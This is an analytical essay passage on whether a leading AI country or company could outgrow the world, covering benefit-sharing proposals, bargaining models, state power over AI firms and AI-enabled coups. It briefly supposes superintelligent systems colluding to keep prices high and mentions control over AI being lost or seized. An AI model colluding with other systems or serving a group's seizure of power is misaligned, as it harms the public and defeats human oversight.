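The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about advanced AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. They expect organisations, laws and safety testing to slow adoption, however fast the methods improve. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign them around it. If AI follows that pattern, a leader's rivals will have decades to adopt it, and slow adoption will also limit how quickly a superintelligence can change the world.

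The evidence from 2026 partly supports this view. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI at their firms, even though AI had improved enormously. This is evidence against a fast economic route that depends on existing firms. It is much weaker evidence about an AI company that uses its AI systems to improve those same systems, because that company doesn't have to wait for customers. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is more relevant to that case, and suggests that AI progress doesn't yet sustain itself but is getting closer. New factories designed for robots would also avoid much of the rebuilding that delayed electrification.

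Armed forces would have to adopt whatever a superintelligence invented, and in peacetime they do this slowly. The United States chose a maker for its F-35 fighter in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015. War can make adoption much faster. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and around two million in 2024, so decades seem too long an estimate when governments treat a contest as urgent. But Russia expanded its drone production almost as quickly, and neither side gained a decisive advantage.

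## Offering rivals a share of the gains

If a country or company seemed about to dominate the world, its rivals would have reason to sabotage it, attack it or unite against it. Several writers on AI propose that the leader pay its rivals to accept its lead. If AI multiplied world output, the leader could make every other country far richer than today and still keep nearly all the gains.

Suppose the leader produces 80 units a year and its rival 20, and AI then raises the total from 100 to 10,000. If the leader gave the rival 1 per cent of the new total, the rival would have 100 units, five times its original income, and the leader would have 9,900. But the rival's share of the total would have fallen from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and it would depend on the leader to keep paying.

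### What the proposals offer, and to whom

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies make the offer. The coalition would build AI quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and then share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. Amodei compares this with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year. At that rate sub-Saharan Africa, where income is about $2,000 a head, would reach China's present income in about ten years.

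Amodei also hopes AI that dictators can't block will help dissidents organise, and that the democracies might turn their lead into an "eternal 1991". The Chinese government could reasonably conclude from his essay that it would lose power if it accepted the benefits. The plan also depends on China failing to catch up after losing access to chips. If China could catch up, Mateusz argues, the United States would have only a short time to turn its lead into a settlement. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the whole strategy as bad for American security. He expects a race in which both sides neglect safety and lose control of what they build, leaving no gains to share.

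Aschenbrenner would ask less of rival governments. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes that the United States make its offer once it has clearly won. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. Aschenbrenner doubts that any earlier treaty would hold, because a country that secretly resumed work could gain a decisive lead within months. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when both sides kept thousands of warheads and a few extra ones would have changed little. His reasoning also counts against his own deal, since the United States could break its promises without much risk once it had won.

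*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies, rather than governments, promise to donate part of their future profits for the benefit of humanity, long before any of them could earn enormous profits. Each company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

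| Company's yearly profits, as a share of world output | Donation, as a share of profits | Donation, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 10% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 44% | 22% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would donate $488 billion, or about $49 for each of ten billion people. The promise costs little if a company makes it early. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. At a 10 per cent chance, it would be about $6.5 billion.

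Supporters of a windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, prefer donations to a tax in one respect, because the money could cross borders and so might make countries compete less fiercely for AI's benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies deciding whether to sign. The companies gained from signing in a wide range of cases, and rarely wanted to withdraw after learning how advanced their competitors were. This result holds only if the companies believe one another's promises. A court can enforce a contract between companies, but no court could enforce one against a state whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's. That state could also stop its own companies from sending money abroad.

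Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments anywhere be able to own shares in them, including governments that the host country regards as rivals. In his fullest example, a single American company leads and any one foreign country can own up to perhaps 20 per cent of it. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", because investors can already buy shares in some leading developers. He argues that it would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people.

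If world output were 10,000 units a year and the company's profits were a tenth of that, a 20 per cent stake would earn 200 units a year. That is ten times the rival's present income, but only 2 per cent of world output. The rival would have to buy the stake, however, and the price would already reflect what investors expected the company to earn. The rival would therefore make an exceptional gain only if AI turned out better than the market had expected, or if the rival got the shares cheaply.

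### Five times the income, a twentieth of the share

Political scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a state would accept a bargain like this. Robert Keohane and others held that states cooperate when each expects to gain in absolute terms. Joseph Grieco replied in 1988 that a state also asks who gains more, because a partner might later become an enemy. He wrote a state's utility as

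U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap. In the example, the rival's utility changes from 20 − 60k to 100 − 9,800k, so it gains only if k is below about 0.008. A rival that minded a unit of the gap even a hundredth as much as it valued a unit of income would refuse to be five times richer. If it kept its 20 per cent share, it would accept for any k up to a third.

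Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a gap in gains matters to a state when the other side could profitably use it in war. If war would do too much damage to everyone, a state can consider only its own gains. Duncan Snidal added that relative gains matter less when there are many states, since one that refuses a good deal falls behind those that accept. Snidal's point probably applies more to middling powers than to China. If Germany accepted American AI, France would have a strong reason to accept it too. For a nuclear power, the gap would matter mainly if the leader's extra output paid for a working missile defence.

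Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that fast growth makes a bigger share less worth fighting for. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagines two sides dividing resources that will grow 1,000-fold, and assumes that people value each doubling about equally. A side that started with half and kept half would gain ln 1,000, or 6.9. If it seized nine tenths instead, it would gain ln 1,800, or 7.5. If a failed attempt meant missing all the growth, the attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below about 8 per cent. For a side that valued every unit of resources equally, that threshold would be about 44 per cent.

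Drexler admits that the logarithm alone isn't enough to support his argument, because moving from half to nine tenths of the total adds 0.6 to it however much resources grow. He also relies on the observation that someone living on $100,000 a year cares far more about reaching $200,000 than about whether a windfall is $100 million or $200 million. This supports his argument if leaders face one decision about the whole change. If they made many small decisions, each could look like the old contest over a fixed amount. Drexler also concedes that the wish for power over others remains a problem. He claims that unequal countries could still be secure from one another. His argument depends on this, because a government that fears conquest doesn't think about its share as a consumer would.

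The leader's offer would also have to beat what the rival could achieve alone. Under Davidson's equation, a rival that started at 20 against the leader's 80 would reach only about 27 by the time the leader had 9,900, so an offer of 100, or 1 per cent of the combined total, would be generous. Under the weaker acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, the rival would reach about 180 alone, so the same offer would be a bad deal.

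### Why the rival might not believe the promise

Even a rival that cared only about wealth would accept a share of the gains only if it believed the leader would keep paying. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't commit to not demanding more later, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war even when neither side has misjudged the other.

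In a simple model, the world produces 1 unit a year, which the leader and the rival divide. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war permanently destroys 20 per cent of output. The rival has a 0.4 chance of winning a war this year. Each side values next year's output at 0.9 of this year's, so 1 unit a year for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. War this year is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 to the rival.

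By next year, the leader's AI has reduced the rival's chance of winning to 0.02. A war would then bring the rival an average of 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016 units a year, and the leader has no reason to pay more than that to avoid one. Even if the leader hands over everything the world produces this year, peace is worth only

1 + 0.9 × 0.016 × 10 = 1.14

to the rival. It fights, although the war destroys 2 of the 10 units they could have divided.

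Growth might remove this problem. Suppose output rises 100-fold from next year, but only if there is peace, because a war would wreck the chip factories, data centres and trade that growth requires. The leader then pays the rival 1.6 units a year, which is more than the whole world produces now. Peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.6 × 10, or 15.4, to the rival, while war is still worth only 3.2. In this case, any growth above about 15-fold would be enough to keep the peace.

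But if the winner of a war also got the growth, war would be worth 0.4 × 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 100 × 10), or about 288.

| What happens to output | Value of war to the rival | Value of peace, at most | Share of later output the leader would have to guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 3.2 | 1.14 | 24% |
| 100-fold growth, only under peace | 3.2 | 15.4 | 0.24% |
| 100-fold growth, whoever wins | 288 | 15.4 | 32% |

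The last column gives the share that would make peace as good as war for a rival, if the leader could bind itself to the offer. A quarter of 1 per cent is enough if war would destroy the growth, but the leader has to guarantee almost a third of total output if the growth would survive. A country holding the most shares Bostrom would allow, 20 per cent, would get less than that even if the company produced the entire world's output.

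So the proposal depends much more on how much growth would survive a war than on how large the growth would be. In the model, war becomes the better choice once the winner can expect more than about fivefold growth. AI might well give the winner that much, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres could keep its own. But a nuclear war probably wouldn't leave much growth for anyone. If the winner would otherwise get all the growth, peace is the better choice only if a war now would destroy at least about 96 per cent of output.

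The figure of 288 also assumes that a government cares only about the average result. Suppose instead that it values each doubling of its income equally, as in Drexler's argument, and must choose between a certain 100 units and a war that offers a 40 per cent chance of 8,000. It would choose war only if defeat left it with more than about 5 units, a quarter of its present income. Few governments could expect to keep that much after losing a war for control of the world.

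Even where growth requires peace, the bargain holds only if the rival keeps some chance of winning a later war. If that chance fell below about 0.3 per cent, the leader would offer so little that the rival would do better to fight now. A leader that wanted to keep the peace this way would therefore have a reason not to perfect its missile defences, or at least to convince its rival that they were imperfect.

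### Making the promise hold

A guarantee would help if the leader would still lose something by breaking it after becoming much stronger. Bostrom considers this problem because foreign shareholders would fear that the American government might seize the company. He suggests that the government pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Wealthy and influential Americans would also own shares, and would oppose any seizure that threatened their property.

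That might protect investors based in friendly countries. A rival would worry most about a crisis, when a claim on foreign assets can be worth little, as the freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022 showed. Its shares might also give it little influence over the company. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares have one vote and others 1,000, and only citizens of countries that accept certain AI rules can buy the 1,000-vote shares. If a tenth of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, a rival that owned 20 per cent of the company in one-vote shares would have about 0.2 per cent of the votes.

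Bostrom concedes that such a stake wouldn't make America's rivals abandon their own AGI projects now, even if they trusted the United States to respect their property. They would still fear that it would refuse to sell them the most capable AI. He hopes that owning shares would make them hurry less, and that they might stop if racing became plainly suicidal.

Shared control of chips would give other countries stronger protection than a legal claim. In Bostrom's version, each of several countries uses a secret digital key to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centres down by staying silent. No single country could extort the leader by threatening a shutdown, but a rival without five allies would have no protection.

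The leader could also escape the arrangement by building more chips without locks. If its stock doubled every year this way, the locked chips would be half the total after one year and an eighth after three. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check every new data centre and chip factory. Bostrom also suggests putting some of the company's data centres abroad, where a host government could seize them if the United States broke its word. This is the most convincing guarantee of the group, because the host would have physical control of the chips. But it would also give away part of the lead, because chips placed in China to protect it from American bad faith could also run China's own AI.

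A joint project would avoid handing control to one country's company. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models the project on Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network from the 1960s. Member countries owned shares and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Forethought wants such a project to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Intelsat never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival called Intersputnik. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from many countries could keep its secrets. He accepts that China might be more willing to close its own programme for an intergovernmental project than for an American company, but thinks both are remote possibilities at present.

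The leader could also share the benefits in stages, before it became too powerful for the rival to respond. Each side would then risk only one instalment at a time. A nervous recipient would value benefits that the leader can't take back more than a subscription that the leader can cancel. Once a country knows how to make a cure, or has a working power station and the skills to repair it, it no longer depends on the leader's goodwill. American officials shared knowledge of this kind when they explained to the Soviet Union how to put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) attributes this to a shared interest in preventing accidents, and to the simplicity of the early locks, which the Americans could describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. Few of AI's most valuable products would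 be as safe to share.

Drexler would rather make conquest impractical, so that less depends on promises. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he proposes that rivals use AI to design and build defensive weapons, and to verify that neither side is preparing to attack. He illustrates the choice with invented payoffs. Each side gets 95 if both settle for defence. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, either could win or lose.

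By these numbers, a side could still gain 5 by cheating on one that had limited itself to defence, so the arrangement needs inspections. If discovery let the other side rearm in time and left the cheater with an average payoff of zero, a 5 per cent chance of discovery would remove the incentive to cheat. But Drexler acknowledges that his figures may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or regaining sacred territory. If domination were worth 200, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheating. He also assumes that advanced AI will make defence easier than attack, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

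### What earlier bargains achieved

The closest precedents come from nuclear history. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control and shared its peaceful benefits. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began. Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union also did not want to stop its own bomb programme, so a different order might not have saved the plan.

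The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much better. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, and only nine now have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner calls this the only approach shown to work, though he adds that American military power ultimately supported it.

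Civilian nuclear assistance has sometimes helped countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received such assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. A leader that shared AI would face a greater risk of this kind, because the same AI model can do both civilian and military work.

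The treaty also required very little of America's main rival, the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it and kept its arsenal. It is therefore better evidence that a leader can win over countries that aren't competing for first place than that it can win over a rival. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends sharing AI resources to persuade states behind the frontier to join a treaty. It cites work by Claire Dennis and colleagues suggesting that leading states might also like the idea, because it could increase their share of the world market.

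A leader with less than half of world output could benefit greatly from winning over countries such as India and Brazil, since its rivals could outgrow it only by uniting. Paying these countries to stay out of a hostile bloc would probably be easier than paying China to accept defeat. But China could bid for them too, which would raise the price. They might gain more from this competition than from anything the winner promised for later.

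The closest precedent for a superpower giving up its position for money is the Soviet Union's acceptance of German reunification in 1990. West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks and lend another 3 billion without interest, largely to cover the withdrawal of Soviet troops from East Germany, and Moscow let the united country stay in NATO. During the talks, Western officials had spoken of not moving NATO further east. Historians dispute whether this was a promise, but no treaty included it, and in 2004 NATO admitted three former Soviet republics. The Soviet Union was already in economic crisis when it made the deal, and it still kept thousands of nuclear warheads, so an AI leader that wanted its rivals to disarm would be asking for much more.

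Countries that gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes have had mixed experiences, and any government considering an AI leader's guarantee would know about two that were later attacked. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels to overthrow its government. Neither example proves that nuclear weapons would have prevented the attack.

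Talks between the United States and China have so far focused on safety. Both were among more than 20 countries that acknowledged the dangers of advanced AI at a British summit in 2023, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

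Like the advice on nuclear locks, a channel for incidents can help both sides without changing which is ahead. It gives neither side a claim on the other's output or control over its chips. A dialogue could become the place to negotiate those terms, and both governments would have more to bargain with now, while neither has a decisive lead, than after one had won.

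## Whether the lead would belong to companies or states

Governments negotiate about AI that private companies build. If AI made one economy dominant, the power might go to the country where the machines were located, to the company that owned them, or to whichever government could tax that company or give it orders. For example, a factory in one country can belong to a company based in another, and an order from that company's government can stop the factory from working.

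### A German factory with American robots

Suppose robots in a German factory add 100 units a year to the value of the materials they use, and the German workers who look after them earn 10. An American company owns the robots and the AI that runs them. German GDP rises by 100, because the production happens in Germany. The German government taxes the other 90 at about 30 per cent and collects 27. The remaining 63 goes to the American owner and counts towards American national income, because national income measures what a country's residents earn wherever they earn it.

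The figures change if the factory pays a fee for the AI, because the fee counts as an American export and a German import.

| Arrangement | German GDP | American GDP | German national income | American national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company owns the robots and charges no fee for the AI | 100 | 0 | 37 | 63 |
| American company owns the robots and charges its factory 50 | 50 | 50 | 22 | 78 |
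| German company owns the robots and pays 50 for American AI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| German company owns the robots and pays only 5, because AI companies compete | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |

When the American company owns the factory, charging the fee doesn't change what happens there. The company sets the price of a sale to itself, which moves half of the output to the American accounts. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there on paper. Bookkeeping could therefore change a country's share of world output a good deal.

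In the public discussion of his Forethought piece, Davidson pointed out that Germany could tax whatever American companies produced on its soil. Kokotajlo compared this with colonial trade, which was often peaceful. Europeans built factories, mines and plantations in Africa, the Americas and India, but those places did not end up in charge. He also doubted that the tax money would buy much that mattered, because a company with the only superintelligence would keep its best technology for itself and refuse to sell anything that would help a buyer compete with it.

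That argument depends on the monopoly lasting. If Germany could buy equally good robots from someone else, its 27 units a year would let it build an industry of its own.

### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson also asks in his Forethought piece whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable systems. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then keep it by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Since AI would by then do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour.

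The company would still need machines for that labour to direct, and Davidson assumes it would have to own more than half of the world's physical capital. He estimates the world's total at $400 trillion, four times a world output of roughly $100 trillion, as a footnote in the Forethought piece explains. A company spending $1 trillion a year would take two centuries to buy half of that, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

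Davidson generously assumes that the company has $1 trillion of capital and nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion everyone else has. But he estimates that just after AGI, capital would double about once a year. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need a monopoly for more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

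Davidson later moved his starting point from AGI to the end of the intelligence explosion, which gives the company more time. He originally reasoned that a company still behind in physical capital when the others developed AGI would stay behind. The others would have more factories, so they would build more machines in the next round than the company had ever built, learn more from building them, and improve faster. This assumes that they could learn as much from each machine as the company could. A company whose AI was still much smarter might learn more from each one, and it would also have had time to build several generations of machines, each improving on the last. So Davidson now thinks the company has to overtake the others in physical capital only by the time their AI becomes about as good as its own.

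His revised scenario has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital, and a stock of robots that doubles in a month at first and then faster. The size of that speed-up matters a great deal. The table assumes that the growth rate doubles after every five doublings of the stock, which is the slow end of the range he and Hadshar drew from other industries.

| Starting capital | How it grows | Length of monopoly | Company's capital at the end |
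|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Doubles every month | 9 months | $512 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Doubles every year | 9 months | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | Doubles every month | 6 months | $16 trillion |
| $250 billion | Doubles in a month at first, then speeds up | 6 months | Over $400 trillion, after about five and a half months |
| $250 billion | Doubles in a year at first, then speeds up | 6 months | $0.36 trillion |

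The initial doubling time determines the result. Binder calculates that factories using today's methods could not double much faster than every ten months, so the company would need a kind of machine that nobody has yet designed, and would need it early. Davidson says he would still bet against the company on the economics alone, though he finds its success more plausible than he did at first.

Kokotajlo is more confident, and thinks a company could outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. It would sell drugs, games, software and advice, spend the money on raw materials and labour, and use those to build an economy of robots. Once that economy was large enough, the company would no longer need the money. He puts the chance that superintelligent systems could design and build very small self-copying machines within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agrees that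 it is above 5 per cent. They disagree mostly about how quickly superintelligence could replace the machines industry uses now, and there is no evidence from experience on that question.

### How large AI companies are now

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue run rate, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, was $47 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is roughly a twentieth of 1 per cent of world output, which is about $120 trillion a year.

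None of these figures has been publicly audited. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that no public document yet contains audited accounts. The reported figures also conflict. Quartz gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $10 billion, but The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) puts the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025 and just over $9 billion in January 2026, which would make $10 billion in 2025 impossible.

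Comparing revenue between companies is harder still because they record it differently. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic records some sales through cloud platforms gross, while OpenAI records certain cloud sales net. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $30, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $70.

Revenue also overstates what a company adds to world output, because it includes the cost of everything the company buys from others. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay one supplier, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

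The company's revenue rose from $4 billion to $65 billion in a year, which is four doublings. About ten more at the same pace would take two and a half years and bring its revenue to half of today's world output. This is a poor forecast, because customers could not pay such sums unless AI had already made the economy much larger. But such fast growth is a reason not to be reassured by a company's small share of the economy today.

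Competition would limit the share more reliably. Suppose AI could do a job for $5 that a customer would otherwise pay people $100 to do. A company with a monopoly could charge nearly $100. If two companies sold equally good systems, they would undercut each other until the price came close to $5, and customers would keep most of the saving. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. If AI doubled world output and its makers captured 2 per cent of the gain, they would have 1 per cent of the new total.

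Anthropic's profits are small so far. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that the company expected its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, or about 5 per cent. Heavy research spending also lowers profits, so this is weak evidence about competition. One reader of Davidson's piece doubted that competition would survive, because there might be only a few AI companies, and their superintelligent systems might collude to keep prices high unless strong regulation stopped them.

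### What a government can do to a company

A government that wanted the lead for itself could tax the company, break it up, restrict its sales, order it to work for the state or take it over. Some of these measures would take much longer than others, which matters in a race that might last nine months.

A state could slow the company's growth by taxing its output. A levy of 30 per cent on everything the machines made, collected before the company could reinvest it, would reduce nine monthly doublings to 6.3, leaving the company with $79 trillion instead of $512 trillion. An ordinary tax on profits would do much less. Since 2025 American law has again let companies deduct the full cost of new machines in the year they buy them, so a company that put all its earnings into machines might owe almost nothing.

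Antitrust law is probably too slow to stop a company from taking the lead. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. A year later the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Compulsory orders can be faster, taking effect in days. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government contracts first, and in 2020 Donald Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators.

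Governments have also taken over whole industries quickly. The United States took control of most of its railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without Congress's approval, the Supreme Court made him return them after eight weeks. Nationalisation used to carry the risk that skilled staff would leave, but a government that took over the data centres would need far fewer skilled staff if AI did most of the research.

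In June 2026, the United States used export controls on a frontier AI company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

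National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the export-control order, and describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

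The reasons are much less clear, and the government has not published its letter. Officials acted after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other public models could do the same things. A separate single-source report suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access, but Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global.

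Whatever the reasons, a letter shut down a leading company's best product within hours. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chip shipments that inspectors can track. In this case Anthropic's control over its own servers served as the chokepoint, because foreigners were using the model without having a copy. The order would have achieved little if the model had already been on computers abroad or if the company had refused to obey.

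The episode also shows how a government could try to keep AI from spreading, though this method had the drawback of cutting off Americans too. OpenAI said it was complying with a similar request to initially limit a new release to a small group of trusted partners, and warned that such oversight should not become permanent.

### What a company can do in return

Davidson expects a company with a monopoly to lobby hard, warn that interfering with it would damage the economy, fight antitrust cases in court and make the government depend on its services. Anthropic did some of this on a small scale. It obeyed the order on Fable 5 but disputed it publicly, warning that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic officials went to Washington to negotiate, and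 the controls lasted less than three weeks.

The company went to court in a separate dispute, after the Defense Secretary labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. The government usually reserves that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries. News Anyway reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the label, while a federal judge put it on hold. If a lawsuit took a year or two, the delay would help a company whose machines doubled every month far more than it would help the government.

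A company would gain more leverage over a state from the state's dependence on it than from lawsuits. When the government began to ease the controls, it first allowed selected American companies and government agencies to have Mythos 5, so agencies were among the customers who wanted it back. A state whose tax offices, hospitals and armed forces all ran on one company's systems would hesitate to switch them off. It could reduce the risk by buying from several suppliers, but not if one company had a monopoly.

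A company's threat to move abroad is less convincing. It can change its legal address, but its data centres and power supply stay where they are, and sending its models abroad would be an export that the government could forbid. The threat to build new factories elsewhere is stronger. Binder, like Davidson, expects the robots to go wherever the law allows them. But a company that moved would still be subject to a government, and a small host country might be less able to protect it from the United States.

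### A company with its own army

England's East India Company gained far more political and military power than any modern company has. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and for about 150 years it mostly traded from posts on the Indian coast. After its army won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it became the real power in Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. By the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, according to the historian William Dalrymple.

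The British state gradually took over the East India Company. In 1772, short of money after a famine in Bengal and years of heavy military spending, the company asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate how it governed. In 1784 Parliament placed the company's political decisions under a government board. It ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took the company's territory and army, and the company dissolved in 1874.

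Parliament took 85 years to go from lending the East India Company money in 1773 to taking over its rule of India in 1858, although the company always depended on Britain for its charter, its credit and the protection of the Royal Navy. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, which slowed reform. An AI company that built its own machines might need less from its government, but it would have far less time to exploit any delay. The case suggests that whether a company or a state prevails may matter little to everyone else, since Indians remained under foreign rule when the Crown replaced the company.

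### When one group controls both

The same people might also come to control both the company and the state. Davidson thinks a small group that seized the leading country in a coup could have a better chance of outgrowing the rest of the world than an ordinary government, because it could coordinate the whole economy.

Suppose a country has 100 equal firms, and one of them can earn $1 billion by selling a robot design abroad. The sale helps foreigners catch up, which will cost the country's firms $5 billion in later income. The seller bears only a hundredth of that loss, $50 million, so it sells. A single owner of all 100 firms would refuse, because it would lose $5 billion to gain $1 billion.

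This is why Davidson thinks a single company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a country could. But the company would have to own the products as well as the AI. A company that had designed the new robots itself would stop German customers from using its AI to copy them, while one that only rented out AI to robot designers would be as willing to serve German copiers as American inventors.

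If no company outgrew the world alone, Davidson sees no obvious reason why the lead should be limited to the United States. ASML, which is Dutch, and TSMC, which is Taiwanese, have more to offer an AI company than most American firms do. Only a government that restricted trade, or a group that had seized the government, would keep the lead within the country.

Obedient AI could make such a seizure easier. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. Some rulers who live on oil money already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. A reader of Davidson's piece added that nothing would then keep the winning group as large as a nation. A smaller group could keep secrets more easily and would share the gains among fewer people.

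Until machines can do the work of police, soldiers and officials, anyone staging a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of people, who can refuse. The danger would be greatest once one supplier's systems ran both the economy and the armed forces, because whoever could secretly control those systems would no longer need that cooperation.

That position could come about without anything that looked like a coup. Kokotajlo finds it all too plausible that the leading company would persuade the government to pool every company's computing power in one national project to beat China. The project might legally be a joint effort, while the leading company's managers took charge and its AI ran on most of the chips. A government worried about this could insist on keeping several separate suppliers, but progress would be slower when the government most feared falling behind.
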